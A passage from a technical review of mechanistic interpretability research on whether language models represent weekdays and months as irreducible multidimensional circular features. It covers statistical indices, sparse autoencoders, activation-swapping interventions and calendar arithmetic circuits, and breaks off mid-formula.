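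Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling in a real language model using Gemma Scope autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If many latents tile one low-dimensional shape, each should have a neighbour that points in nearly the same direction. Few latents had such a neighbour. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97, but in the one they investigated, each of those neighbours had stopped firing. They leave open whether tiling is common in practice.

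The check can detect only fine tiling. For neighbouring latents to reach a cosine of 0.97, they must be within 14 degrees of each other, which takes about 26 latents around a circle. With seven evenly spaced latents, one for each day of the week, neighbours have a cosine of only 0.62. The check would therefore have missed the coarse tiling that distorts M most.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. They gave the model sentences that varied along one concept, such as temperature, colour or day of the week. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance.

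The explained variance levelled off only well after there were as many latents as dimensions. If a compact group of latents captured the concept, it should have levelled off at that point. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, meaning that many latents with overlapping ranges each cover part of the shape and no small group accounts for it. On the weekday manifold, they found latents selective for individual days.

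The same pattern had appeared in a synthetic test with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Small groups of latents captured the shapes best when the autoencoder could use about four latents per input. With a tighter limit, the shapes were split across unrelated latents, and with a looser one, redundant latents dominated.

Dilution harms M less than one-at-a-time tiling does, because several overlapping latents can reproduce a curve if the group contains all of them. Whether it does depends on how researchers form the groups. Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between dictionary vectors, the measure Engels and colleagues used, failed to recover the three groups. Grouping latents by how often they are active together worked better. The test was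 small, and cosine similarity did find the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, but it may have missed or split other features.

Bhalla and colleagues also found that reconstructions from an incomplete group of three latents for days or colours distorted the shape. Projecting the model's original activations onto the space spanned by the same three latents' dictionary vectors reproduced the shape more faithfully.

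The same approach would improve the test for irreducibility. A researcher would use the latents to choose the plane and the active inputs, then compute S and M from the original activations projected onto that plane. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral 7B's activations on weekday prompts onto the plane found by the autoencoder and still saw a circle, but they report no S or M for those points. Other features that aren't quite perpendicular to the plane would add noise, which would blur a thin ring and lower its S. If a group scored well on both the reconstructions and the projected activations, its shape would be much less likely to be a product of the autoencoder.

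## The weekday, month and year circles put to the test

Engels and colleagues tried the two indices on about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They grouped the latents into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their dictionary vectors and looked at plots of roughly half of the clusters. In three clusters, the points formed rings in calendar order, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. They found these rings by eye and computed the scores afterwards.

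### What the ranks show

The first ranking scored each cluster by S multiplied by 1 − M, with ε set to 0.1. Out of 1,000 clusters, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. A second ranking sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by the smaller of its two positions. The weekdays came 8th, the years 12th and the months 105th. At most 104 clusters can be in the top 52 on at least one index, so the months, at 105th, were no higher than 53rd on either.

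If the scores were unrelated to ring shape, three given clusters would all rank in the top 28 about once in 50,000 tries, and in the top 105 about once in 900. The indices clearly respond to the kind of shape the researchers had noticed. But a thin ring has a high S by construction, and the researchers had picked these clusters because they looked like rings, so the high scores partly repeat the original observation.

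The ranks also don't give a false-alarm rate, because that would require an independent way to decide which of the other 25 clusters in the top 28 are irreducible. They don't give a miss rate either, because nobody had looked at half of the clusters. The months' fall from 28th to 105th shows how much a cluster's rank depends on the formula for combining the indices, which Engels and colleagues describe as one of many possible choices.

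They plotted the other top clusters twice, coloured by the current token and by the next token. Every cluster has a clear pattern when coloured by the current token. This is weak evidence of irreducibility, because a set of mutually exclusive tokens, each with its own spot in the plane, would look the same. When coloured by the next token, two clusters, "such" and "B", show some grouping that the current token doesn't explain. They suggest that these might be belief states, which are representations of the probabilities a model assigns to hidden facts about the text. Earlier work had found belief states in toy models.

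The search in Mistral 7B used an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on layer 8, too many for the same clustering method. Engels and colleagues instead linked each latent to the two whose dictionary vectors were most similar to its own, removed every link with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters, of which they inspected roughly 2,000 by eye. They found the weekday and month rings again, but no other feature that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They don't know whether other such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, are missed by the clustering, or are hard to interpret.

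### What a perfect polygon scores

We can get a sense of what the rings should score from an ideal case in which a network stores its items as equally common points exactly at the corners of a regular polygon.

For the weekdays this is a heptagon. Turn it so that one corner lies on the horizontal axis. The other six corners form three pairs, and the two corners in a pair have the same horizontal coordinate. All seven vertical coordinates are different, so the vertical coordinate identifies the day and leaves no uncertainty about the horizontal one. The mutual information is therefore the whole entropy of the horizontal coordinate:

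(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.95 bits.

If neither axis is a symmetry axis of the heptagon, no two corners share a coordinate, and the mutual information is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If one is, six of the corners form pairs that share a coordinate, and the mutual information falls to its minimum, S, of 1.95 bits. For M, a line through two corners contains 2/7 of the points, and at ε = 0.1 the band around it is too narrow to include a third corner.

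If the dodecagon of months is turned so that the axes pass through the midpoints of edges, each coordinate has six possible values, with two corners at each, and an entropy of 2.585 bits. The joint entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.585 bits, so the mutual information is 2.585 + 2.585 − 3.585 = 1.585 bits. A band at the rim is wide enough to hold one corner and both its neighbours, so M is 3/12.

| Polygon | S (bits) | M at ε = 0.1 | S × (1 − M) |
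|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Square | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Heptagon | 1.95 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Octagon | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Dodecagon | 1.58 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

The square scores zero because four evenly spaced items on a circle are equivalent to two independent binary features. If the items are the seasons, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, one side of the square separates winter and spring from summer and autumn, the first half of the year from the second. The perpendicular side separates spring and summer from autumn and winter, the light half from the dark half. Each of the four combinations occurs once, so a network with two such yes-or-no features would produce the same four points as a network with a circle of seasons, and no statistic computed from the points could distinguish the two networks.

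S also doesn't rise steadily as a polygon gets closer to a circle. When the number of corners n is a multiple of four, S is log₂(n/4), so the octagon scores barely half as much as the heptagon. An odd number of corners prevents coordinates from coinciding on both axes at once, which keeps S high. The perfect heptagon scores higher than the perfect dodecagon, just as the real weekdays score higher than the real months. This match could easily be a coincidence, because the real scores also depend on noise, how common each word is, and the averaging over several planes.

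If each day is a round cloud around its corner, with independent horizontal and vertical noise, the noise can only lower S from its ideal value of 1.95 bits. In a large sample, a score well above 1.95 would therefore suggest that the weekday points don't form seven round clusters. A continuous thin circle, for example, scores about 2.5 bits on the 40 × 40 grid.

Neither index uses the labels, so S and M would be the same if the days were out of order. The order is strong, separate evidence. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, treating rotations and reflections as the same arrangement, and twelve items in about 20 million, so the months are very unlikely to fall into calendar order by chance.

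### Do seven clusters make a circle?

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the days lie in clusters at the corners of a heptagon and the months in clusters at the corners of a dodecagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. If the seven day clusters are treated as exact points, they are atoms, and together they count as a mixture under the strict definition. Filling in the gaps would lower M from 0.29 for a perfect heptagon to 0.22 for a perfect circle, but neither index requires the gaps to be filled.

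The continuity criterion in Olah's Anthropic note covers the gaps between days. His example is "midnight on Tuesday", which should fall between Tuesday and Wednesday, and it can be turned into a numerical prediction. Neighbouring days are on average 51.4 degrees apart, so if the angle changes evenly with time, each hour should move the representation by about 2.1 degrees, and midnight should be 25.7 degrees from noon.

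Engels and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mistral 7B. They gave the model phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, took the activations at layer 30, and projected them onto the plane that best separates the seven plain weekday names. The "very early" points moved towards the previous day and the "very late" points towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues call the result a "more continuous circle of times" on their conference poster.

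In the Mistral clusters, a "weekend" representation fell between Saturday and Sunday, and words for the seasons fell among the months, with "winter" between December and January. These tokens show that the rings have room for more than seven or twelve items. But "weekend" is a word that occurs with both Saturday and Sunday, so it could be an eighth cluster at the average of the two. Its position doesn't show that the model can represent arbitrary times between the two days.

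Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test with clock times and with controls. For their main results, they gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 hours of the day and all seven days of the week. The clock time moved the weekday representation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days in this model are between 44 and 60 degrees apart, so the largest shift is about a quarter of what the continuous account predicts for midnight.

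Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", moved the representation by similar amounts. The original Mistral test had no such controls. The model does represent the hour, but 99.8 percent of the variation between hours lies outside the weekday plane. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

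A position between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied how strongly the sentence favoured one day. The activations stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the ring, whereas averaging the two days would have placed an even split halfway between them. At an even split, their distance from the centre was 21 to 27 percent smaller than when the sentence clearly meant one day, while their angle from the nearest day hardly changed. The result is clearest for pairs two or three days apart, because the clusters for neighbouring days overlap too much to separate cleanly.

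The weekday ring therefore does badly by Olah's criterion. The shifts that Engels and colleagues saw are real, since Gupta and colleagues reproduced them, but they are too small and unspecific to show that the angle encodes time. This is evidence against calling the ring a continuous feature, but it doesn't change whether the ring counts as irreducible.

### The ring is the end of a cone

In the three GPT-2 clusters, the ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component is the "intensity" direction, which gives the whole structure a cone shape.

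Olah's idea that a longer vector means a more intense feature predicts this shape, since the rays through all the points of the ring form a cone. In symbols, a day at angle θ with intensity t has the position

t × (α, β cos θ, β sin θ),

where α measures how far the cone extends along its axis and β how wide it opens. Changing t moves the point along its ray, and changing θ moves it around the ring.

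The first component lies along the cone's axis only if the cone is narrow enough. The variance along the axis is α² times the variance of t, and the variance in each direction of the ring is β² times half the average of t². If t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance along the axis is larger when α is more than 1.41 times β, which means every ray is within about 35 degrees of the axis.

A narrow cone also helps explain why clustering by cosine similarity found the weekdays. On a flat ring, the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. If the rays are 35 degrees from the axis, these values rise to about 0.87 and 0.37, because all the directions share a component along the axis. A flat ring with no common intensity direction would be harder to find with this method.

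Because the seven days are discrete, the cone consists of seven rays with empty space between them. Each ray is a one-dimensional feature with a fixed direction and a varying strength, and no two are active together, at least when the text names a single day. The earlier example of three exclusive features spaced 120 degrees apart has the same structure. The result on uncertainty also fits this description, because an uncertain day behaves like a weaker version of one day rather than a blend of two.

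This makes the mixture reading of the weekdays stronger than the scores alone suggest. M for a heptagon is only 0.29, but a low M doesn't rule out a mixture of many pieces, and seven rays in a plane are such a mixture. However, if the rays were seven unrelated, mutually exclusive features, there would be no reason for them to fall into calendar order.

### The ring in ordinary text

Other researchers found the weekday ring again in 2026, in models that were all available by mid-2024. Bhalla and colleagues found it at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and colleagues found it in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, and checked that the shortest closed path connecting the seven days' average positions passes through the days in calendar order.

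Most of the evidence comes from short artificial prompts or from autoencoder reconstructions, both of which omit much of what an activation normally contains. Gupta and colleagues therefore also recorded Llama's layer 28 activation for the final token of nearly 50,000 web text excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday.

In the plane of the ring, the points for each day were widely scattered. They typically lay 0.65 ring radii from the day's average position, while neighbouring days were only about 0.90 radii apart. To find the source of the scatter, Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday at the end of each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven versions with the same preceding text, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and the points formed seven distinct clusters.

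The preceding text therefore mostly shifts all seven days by the same amount in the same direction, without rotating the ring. This is expected if features combine by addition, with the weekday contributing one vector and the context another. It also means that ordinary text doesn't fill the gaps between the days, although it appears to in a plot of the raw activations.

The scatter would have a large effect on S. If we treat it as round and Gaussian, and the seven days as a regular heptagon, S comes out at:

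| Points | S (bits) |
|---|---|
| Seven exact points | 1.95 |
| After subtracting the context | 0.85 |
| Raw activations | 0.04 |

The raw cloud scores 0.04 bits, which makes it hardly distinguishable from a Gaussian cloud and puts it well below the 0.21 bits of a filled disc. Anyone who ran the test on raw activations in the correct plane would conclude that the weekday feature is separable.

The weekday cluster's high rank depends on first removing the other features. The autoencoder removes them but may distort the shape. Swapping the final word avoids that risk and would be a good way to get clean points for S and M. However, it requires knowing in advance which words belong to the feature, so it can only confirm a ring, not discover one. It also makes all seven days equally common, whereas the definition uses their natural frequencies.

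### Why calendar words form circles

A possible explanation lies in the text rather than in the network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words appear near each other. For two words i and j, they define an association score

(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words close together and PᵢPⱼ is what it would be if they occurred independently. The score is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. Earlier work had shown that word-embedding methods such as word2vec in effect learn the leading eigenvectors of the table of these scores.

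Suppose the score for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March and May attract each other exactly as much as October and December. Each row of the table is then the row above it, moved along by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines, which come in pairs with the same eigenvalue. Month i therefore gets the coordinates

a₁ cos(2πi/12), a₁ sin(2πi/12), a₂ cos(4πi/12), a₂ sin(4πi/12), …

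and so on for higher frequencies. If the association fades smoothly as months get further apart, a₁ is the largest of these amplitudes. The first two coordinates trace a circle, and a plot of the two main components shows the months in order around it.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of language models. When they deleted all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table, the months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so such words carry enough information to recover the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, couldn't be used to recover it.

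"May" is an exception because it is also a common verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the months from the reduced table. A language model can use context to tell which "May" is meant. When the prompt makes the meaning clear, the months become more circular from layer to layer.

This theory makes the circle only one part of the representation. Seven weekdays need three cosine–sine pairs, which makes six dimensions, and the circle is the pair with the largest amplitude. In the months' data, association fades roughly exponentially with distance in time. If the same holds for weekdays, the circle can contain at most about two thirds of the variance between the seven words, however slowly the association fades. (For twelve months, the limit is about 63 percent.)

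In six dimensions, the seven weekdays are the corners of a simplex, squashed so that its widest plane shows them in order. A hyperplane can pass through any six of the corners, so M is 6/7, or 0.86, while in the plane of the circle it is only 0.29. The same seven points therefore look like a good candidate for an irreducible feature in two dimensions but like a nearly pure mixture in six. In the Anthropic notes, Olah warned against assuming that everything outside a clean projection is noise, because the remaining dimensions may be needed to give the points the right distances from each other.

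The theory also gives more reason to expect continuity in the months than in the weekdays. Time of year varies continuously, and many words are associated with a season, so words like "winter" may lie between the months at whatever angle fits their use. Gupta and colleagues tested only the weekdays, and point out that a concept with seven discrete values is especially likely to look discrete.

The theory weakens the case for treating a circle as a unit of the network's computation. Months also form a circle in word2vec, which gives each month a fixed vector and does no arithmetic with dates.

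## Irreducible in the data or irreducible for the model

S and M depend only on the distribution of a network's activations. Engels and colleagues computed both indices for GPT-2's weekday cluster from layer 7 activations, so deleting every later layer would leave the scores unchanged. Networks with the same activations would get the same scores whether they used the angle of a weekday, used the two coordinates separately or ignored the plane altogether.

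The main objection to the criteria is that they are purely statistical, which Engels and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They hope to find the variables a network computes with, and a test that doesn't involve the computation can give only indirect evidence about those variables.

### The same weights, two verdicts

Whether a feature counts as irreducible can depend on the texts, even when the network stays the same. Suppose a network places the twelve months at the corners of a regular dodecagon. On texts that mention every month equally often, S is 1.58 bits and M at ε = 0.1 is 0.25. On company accounts that mention only the months that end quarters (March, June, September and December), the points are 90 degrees apart and form a square, which has an S of 0 and an M of 0.5.

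The result under the strict definition also depends on which months are included. Exact points always count as a mixture, but adding a little round Gaussian noise around each month avoids this. The full year is then irreducible, while the four quarter-end months are separable because they form a square whose two coordinates are independent, and the noise in each coordinate is independent too.

The network's weights have not changed, so it would answer a question about May exactly as before. Always using the same corpus, such as the training data, would give each network a single result, but that result would still depend partly on the texts. If two networks handled months in the same way, the one whose training set had more company accounts could score lower.

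### Defining a feature by swapping activations

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe an alternative they considered, called computational reducibility. It starts from a chosen set of prompts and a function h that turns the network's logits, its scores for each possible next token, into an answer. For weekday problems, h could pick the day with the highest logit.

Let M now stand for the rest of the network after the chosen layer, rather than the mixture index. Let x and x′ be the activations at that layer for two prompts, and let P be a projection, which keeps the part of an activation that lies in some subspace and removes everything else. Definition 5 calls that subspace a representation space if, for every pair of prompts,

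h(M((I − P)x + Px′)) = h(M(x′)).

The left side replaces the part of one prompt's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from another prompt. The network must then always give the answer it gives to the other prompt. This compares the network with itself, so the answer doesn't have to be correct.

The formula assumes the answer depends on a single activation, which is only sometimes true. In "Two days from Monday is", later layers read the duration from a different token than the day. Replacing the entire activation at "Monday" with one for "Friday" therefore gives Friday plus the original two days. The definition works if the duration stays fixed, or at a position where the network has already collected both inputs.

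Definition 6 calls a representation space minimal if no other has a lower rank, or number of dimensions. If the minimal rank is above one, the representation is multidimensional. Take a network that stores the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, and reads off whichever day is closest in angle. Replacing only Tuesday's horizontal coordinate with Friday's moves the point to 139 degrees, so the network reads Thursday instead of Friday. Every other single direction also fails for some pair of days, so the minimal rank is two.

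Rank alone can't separate one two-dimensional feature from two simpler ones. If the task is to name the country at a given latitude and longitude, the network needs both numbers, and the minimal rank is again two. Definition 7 is meant to handle this. It calls P reducible if P splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x)).

Running the rest of the network on each part separately and adding the logits gives the same answer as running it on both parts together.

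As written, this definition makes almost nothing reducible, because P₁ and P₂ must each be representation spaces. If an activation takes its P₁ part from a Monday prompt and its P₂ part from a Friday prompt, the answer must be Monday's because P₁ is a representation space, and Friday's because P₂ is one too. This is a contradiction unless some part of the activation outside P determines which answer the model gives. Even then, a minimal space is irreducible, because each half would be a representation space of lower rank. The definition therefore counts latitude and longitude as irreducible in the country task, although they were the standard example of two separate features.

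Dropping that requirement leaves only the equation about adding logits, which is too permissive. Suppose an idealised network adds a duration β to a day α by rotating the circle, and gives each possible answer γ the logit

cos(α + β − γ) = cos α cos(γ − β) + sin α sin(γ − β).

For a fixed duration, the first term uses only the horizontal coordinate of the day and the second uses only the vertical one, so running the two coordinates separately and adding the logits gives exactly the right result. The equation would therefore split the weekday circle into two separate coordinates, even in the network that rotates it.

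Engels and colleagues gave a different reason for not adopting these definitions: the definitions require a specific set of prompts. Researchers can use S and M to rank a thousand clusters before knowing what the clusters represent. A swapping test needs a task, so researchers have to suspect that a network represents weekdays before they write weekday problems.

### The link to group theory

Engels and colleagues claim that when the task is to multiply two elements of a finite group, Definition 7 corresponds to the standard notion of irreducibility in group theory, "specifically, reducibility into a tensor product representation". Reducibility into a tensor product doesn't match the standard definition.

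A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo, such as moving forward by some number of days in the week. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation, so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The representation is reducible if all the matrices map the same smaller subspace, other than the origin alone, into itself. Such a subspace is called invariant. For a finite group acting on real or complex vectors, the whole space then splits into a direct sum of smaller invariant subspaces.

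Invariance does not appear in Definition 7. The ranks of the definition's two parts add up to the rank of P, as in a direct sum, whereas dimensions multiply in a tensor product. An activation is a vector, not a matrix, so the weekday activations can at most be the points obtained by applying the matrices to a common starting point.

The standard definition does give a sensible verdict on the weekdays. Moving forward by a day rotates the circle by 51.4 degrees, and no line through the centre stays in place under that rotation, so the plane is irreducible. (Over the complex numbers it would split into two one-dimensional parts, but activations are real.)

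This criterion can also settle the case of the four seasons, whose points form a square that two yes-or-no features could equally produce. If the network advances by one season, it rotates the square by 90 degrees, which preserves no line, so the plane is irreducible. If it instead flips one feature or the other, each flip preserves both axes, so the plane is reducible. The points are the same in both cases, so using the criterion requires finding out which operation the network performs.

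### Interventions on calendar arithmetic

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles. They gave three models 49 weekday problems, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar problems about months. The problems covered every starting point and every duration up to one full cycle.

| Model | Weekdays correct, of 49 | Months correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
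| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing on this task. The clusters containing them ranked highly on S and M, so passing the statistical test doesn't show that a model uses the feature for the task. GPT-2 may still use the circles for something else, such as predicting which words follow "December", but these experiments didn't test for other uses.

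The weekday scores also depend on the model and the prompt. In *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama model solved 86 percent of 49 nearly identical problems, a Mistral model 59 percent and a Qwen model 77 percent.

Mistral failed all seven problems with a duration of seven days, and 13 of its 18 wrong answers were exactly one day too early. If the model cleanly rotated a point around a circle, seven days should be the easiest duration, because a full turn returns the point to where it started.

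Before intervening, Engels and colleagues fitted what they call a circular probe. They reduced the activations at the day or month token to their five leading principal components, then fitted a linear map from these components to a plane so that each day or month landed as close as possible to its proper position on a circle. To intervene, they moved the activation to the position of another day or month in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. Without the averaging, other copies of the original day or month could interfere.

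They measured success as the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, averaged over 294 swaps for weekdays and 1,584 for months. A negative number means that the model preferred the new answer. For comparison, they also tried:

- replacing the five principal components with those from a prompt about the new item, leaving the rest unchanged;
- replacing the whole activation with the one from that prompt;
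- replacing the whole activation with the average.

In the early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day or month to the final token. So two of the models' 4,096 dimensions were enough to carry nearly all the information the task needed from the day or month token. This is good evidence that the models can use the circle.

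The circle also usually beat the five principal components, but the comparison is uneven because only the circle method erased the old day from the rest of the activation. This difference probably explains the circle's advantage, since its plane lies inside the space of those five components and can't carry more information than they do.

Because of the averaging, the experiment also doesn't test Definition 5, which requires everything outside the subspace to stay as it was. It shows that the circle is sufficient when little else about the day remains, but the model may normally rely on other dimensions too. The published baselines don't include a single line with the same averaging, a comparison that would have tested directly whether two dimensions were necessary.

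### Positions off the circle

Engels and colleagues came closer to testing the number of dimensions by sweeping over the plane. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they moved the activation to each point on a grid of 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day had the highest logit. They concluded that Mistral treats the circle as a multidimensional representation that encodes the day in the angle.

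The result is evidence against a single coordinate. If Mistral used only one, the borders between days would be parallel lines instead of rays from the centre. However, seven one-dimensional features could produce the same map. Each day would have its own fixed direction, and the model would choose the day along whose direction the point lies farthest. That is always the day closest in angle, whatever the point's distance from the centre, so the sweep can't distinguish one feature with an angle from seven overlapping one-dimensional features.

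Gupta and colleagues obtained a finer map in Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the weekday activation around the ring at layer 2 and observed the effect at the end of the sentence in layer 28. A given movement had little effect near each day and a much larger effect between days, so the model's response changed in steps as the activation moved at constant speed. The seven regions of low sensitivity also extended outwards from the ring, like spokes.

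This looks more like seven competing directions than a smooth angle. Part of the pattern comes from the seven weekday words in the output, but a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those words. They caution that researchers don't yet know what causes these low-sensitivity regions or whether the regions reliably mark the states a model normally occupies.

An earlier result had suggested the opposite. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved activations along a curve through the seven days, and the model's answers changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found that the answers change smoothly when the intervention is at a late layer, where the activation translates almost directly into logits. When they intervened at layer 2 on the same prompts, the answers changed in steps.

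### The plane from the sparse autoencoder

The circular probe finds its plane using labels that specify where each day should go on the circle. A stricter test uses the plane that the sparse autoencoder had already found without any information about the task. Engels and colleagues projected Mistral's layer 8 activations onto that plane, fitted a circle within it and repeated the weekday interventions.

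The average logit difference at layer 8 was −2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 with the ordinary circular probe's plane. The new answer therefore became about 7 times as likely as the old one with the autoencoder's plane, and about 13 times as likely with the probe's. The autoencoder's plane transferred better between layers. When applied at layer 6, the layer 8 version still gave −2.32, while the layer 8 version of the ordinary probe had almost no effect, at 0.029.

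This is the most direct link between the search for irreducible features and the model's use of them, because a plane found by clustering latents also encoded the day of the week in a separate task. But Engels and colleagues report the S and M rankings for GPT-2 and the interventions for Mistral and Llama, so no single plane in the paper has both a published score and a demonstrated use. Showing that high scores predict use would require interventions on many planes, including some with low scores.

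### Llama adds numbers instead of turning the circle

A model that uses a circle to answer calendar questions may add by rotation, and Engels and colleagues found some support for this. They subtracted everything in Mistral's final-token activation at layer 25 that the starting day and the duration could explain separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle arranged by the answer. They suggested that the model might use a trigonometric algorithm like those found in small networks trained on modular addition.

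In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. To work out which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

They located the computation by learning subspaces in which swapping activations between two prompts changes the answer predictably. The swap has the same form as in Definition 5 and leaves the rest of the activation in place. It also avoids the problem with the other token, because the expected answer combines the new month with the old duration. At the final token, just before the neurons of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or day produced the expected answer more than 95 percent of the time. Just after those neurons, these swaps mostly stopped working and swaps of the answer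 began to work, so the model combines the two inputs in layer 18.

Feucht and colleagues could recover the circle across layers at the token that names the month or day, but at the final token they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. The answer circle that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral at layer 25 may likewise have been a result of the addition rather than the means of doing it.

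The subspaces that worked best for weekdays and months had eight dimensions, the most that Feucht and colleagues tried. This suggests that the two-dimensional circle is only part of the representation at the point where the model does the sum. It doesn't show that eight dimensions are necessary, because the researchers were looking for the best accuracy rather than the smallest adequate subspace.

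Moving activations between tasks gave the clearest evidence. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Inserting the sum from a month question into an addition problem produced the expected number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both stand for September and would have the same angle on a circle of months.

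Two-dimensional structure still appears in the addition itself. The model represents the sum by its position on several circles, with periods such as 5, 10 and 20, and by whether it is odd or even. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in layer 18. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. The neurons form one group for each period, and the groups write to perpendicular directions.

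The group-theory criterion divides these directions into a plausible list of parts. Adding one to the sum rotates each circle by a fixed angle, so no line in the circle's plane maps to itself. The same step only reverses the sign of the odd–even direction. The circles with larger periods therefore span irreducible planes, and parity is a line. The units of computation for this task include irreducible planes, but not the weekday or month circle that the statistical search found in other models.

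The two sets of experiments are compatible. If later layers convert the day into a number before adding, moving the day around its circle at an early layer can change that number and therefore the answer. The model would then store the input on the circle and do the addition elsewhere. Whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B work this way is an open question, because Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B. But Mistral's failure on every seven-day problem fits addition better than rotation. Similarly, most of the errors that Feucht and colleagues saw for durations of up to one cycle came from problems where the answer had to wrap around to the start.

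### Rays and privileged directions

Olah's proposal in the Anthropic note bases multidimensional features on rays rather than on independence or co-occurrence. In this proposal, every point on a ray has the same meaning, so the meaning can change only if the angle changes.

Under this rule, weekdays and months on concentric circles aren't a valid feature, although Definition 2 counts them as one irreducible feature. The rule excludes them because a ray can't mean Monday near the centre and January further out. Interventions can also test the rule. The sweep in Mistral varied the distance from the centre as well as the angle, and the spokes in Llama show that sensitivity follows a similar radial pattern.

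Olah distinguishes one multidimensional feature from several one-dimensional ones by asking whether any rays are privileged, meaning more natural as units than the others. In a truly multidimensional feature none are, and one could draw infinitely many equally good rays. This question would help with the round Gaussian cloud, for which S is zero at every angle. If the network also treats all directions alike, no pair of axes is privileged and the cloud is better described as one feature. The same test favors describing the weekdays as several features, because seven rays stand out in the sensitivity map. Olah did not give a procedure for answering the question, but measuring sensitivity is one candidate.

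### Manifolds of values

Modell and colleagues start from the concept instead of the points. They take a set of possible values, such as the times of year, and some notion of how close these values are to each other. They then relate this structure to the representation manifold, which is the shape that the values form in activation space.

This removes some of the odd results of Definition 2, because the values stay the same however a network arranges them. Temperature is one continuous quantity whether it lies on a line or an arc, and a torus has the same two angles in either of its forms. The concentric circles for weekdays and months would be two manifolds, because they have different sets of values.

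A drawback of this approach is that a researcher has to choose the values in advance. The researcher can treat a place as one value on a two-dimensional map or as two values, latitude and longitude, on separate lines, and the approach provides no way to decide which is right. It therefore can't resolve the example that motivated the separability condition.

A manifold fitted to a few known values can include positions that have no meaning for the model. Gupta and colleagues use the term "continuous manifold assumption" for the view that every position is meaningful, and they give the weekday ring as a counterexample.

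One can bring use into this approach by comparing the activations with the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues follow Wurgaft and colleagues in treating the output probabilities as points in a second space. For two sets of probabilities p and q, the distance is

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²),

where i runs over the seven days and a single category for all other tokens. If equal steps along the manifold produce equal steps in this space, the network responds to the positions between known values. If the steps in behaviour bunch up between the days, as they do when one intervenes at an early layer, the in-between positions act as borders.

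### Quadratic latents

A third alternative changes the autoencoder. In Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a latent measures a weighted sum of squared projections instead of a position along one direction:

z = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

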